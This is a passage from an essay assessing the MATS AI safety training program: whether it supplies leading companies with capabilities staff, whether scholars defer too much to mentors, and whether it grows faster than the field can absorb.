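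A MATS organiser has since said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. If each safety researcher does one unit of good and each capabilities researcher does *h* units of harm, the program does more good than harm as long as

8 − *h* > 0, or *h* < 8

Kidd estimated that *h* is between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case the program would pass easily. But the estimate was for typical capabilities researchers, and someone training a leading company's next model is not typical. A critic who believes these companies are racing towards disaster could reasonably put *h* above 8, or deny that safety work inside them does a full unit of good.

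Kidd answered the claim that MATS lures outsiders into building AI, but not the claim that it supplies leading companies with well-trained staff. The defence also weakens the case that MATS made a difference, because if most scholars came from communities that already cared about AI risk, it is more likely that many of them would have worked on safety without the program.

### Deference to mentors

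One alumnus wrote in the survey that the most valuable part of the program was quickly absorbing experienced researchers' models of the world. Good teaching does this, but it passes on the researchers' mistakes as efficiently as their insights. A scholar who learns a mentor's error may build an organisation around it, hire people who share it and return to MATS as a mentor. A mentor's opinion also affected a scholar's further funding, so disagreeing openly could put that funding at risk.

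Kidd's advice to "download but don't defer" is a good answer to the charge that MATS encouraged blind deference, and some scholars did criticise their mentors' agendas in public. In the May 2023 reply, Kidd also pointed to seminar speakers with opposing views and noted that scholars spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. But the same group of mentors had chosen all the scholars, who may therefore have shared mistakes that talking to one another couldn't correct.

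MATS could have measured this easily by asking every scholar, before and after the program, how likely each agenda was to succeed. If the answers consistently moved towards the views of the scholar's own mentor, and arguments from other streams had little effect, that would support the critics. MATS does not seem to have published any such results.

### Growing too fast

A young field can train researchers faster than it can use them, because they need jobs, grants and experienced colleagues to check their work. If it trains too many, weak research crowds out good research, and later newcomers learn from the weak research.

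On jobs, Kidd answered that alumni had already started three groups that were hiring, more organisations and funders would probably enter the field, and a four-month extension gave promising scholars more time. Kidd would also count alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment-related work or gained skills for a later job. This is fair, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since almost any technical job teaches useful skills.

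The field grew. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff, whereas a 2022 model predicted 484. The job shortage was therefore less severe than it looked when the first scholars finished, although 39% of the 2024 respondents still wanted job recommendations.

Kidd's case for growth also depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Kidd thought that careful, step-by-step research might be wiser if it was far away, but that with little time left, the field had to pursue many lines of work at once, as far as the supply of good mentors and scholars allowed. A critic who expected slower AI progress could accept all of Kidd's facts and still think MATS was growing too fast.

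In summer 2022, the program hosted 31 scholars in Berkeley for eight weeks. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers for a 12-week program in Berkeley or London.

Kidd said much less about quality than about jobs, and quality is harder to measure. In a later argument about whether MATS scholars had become better or worse, one commenter suggested that the early cohorts were slightly weaker on average but more varied, and so produced more of the very best researchers. The commenter was mostly guessing from how MATS had chosen people. If that is right, the share of alumni who work in alignment is a poor measure of the early program, because a few people's work would matter more than everyone else's employment.
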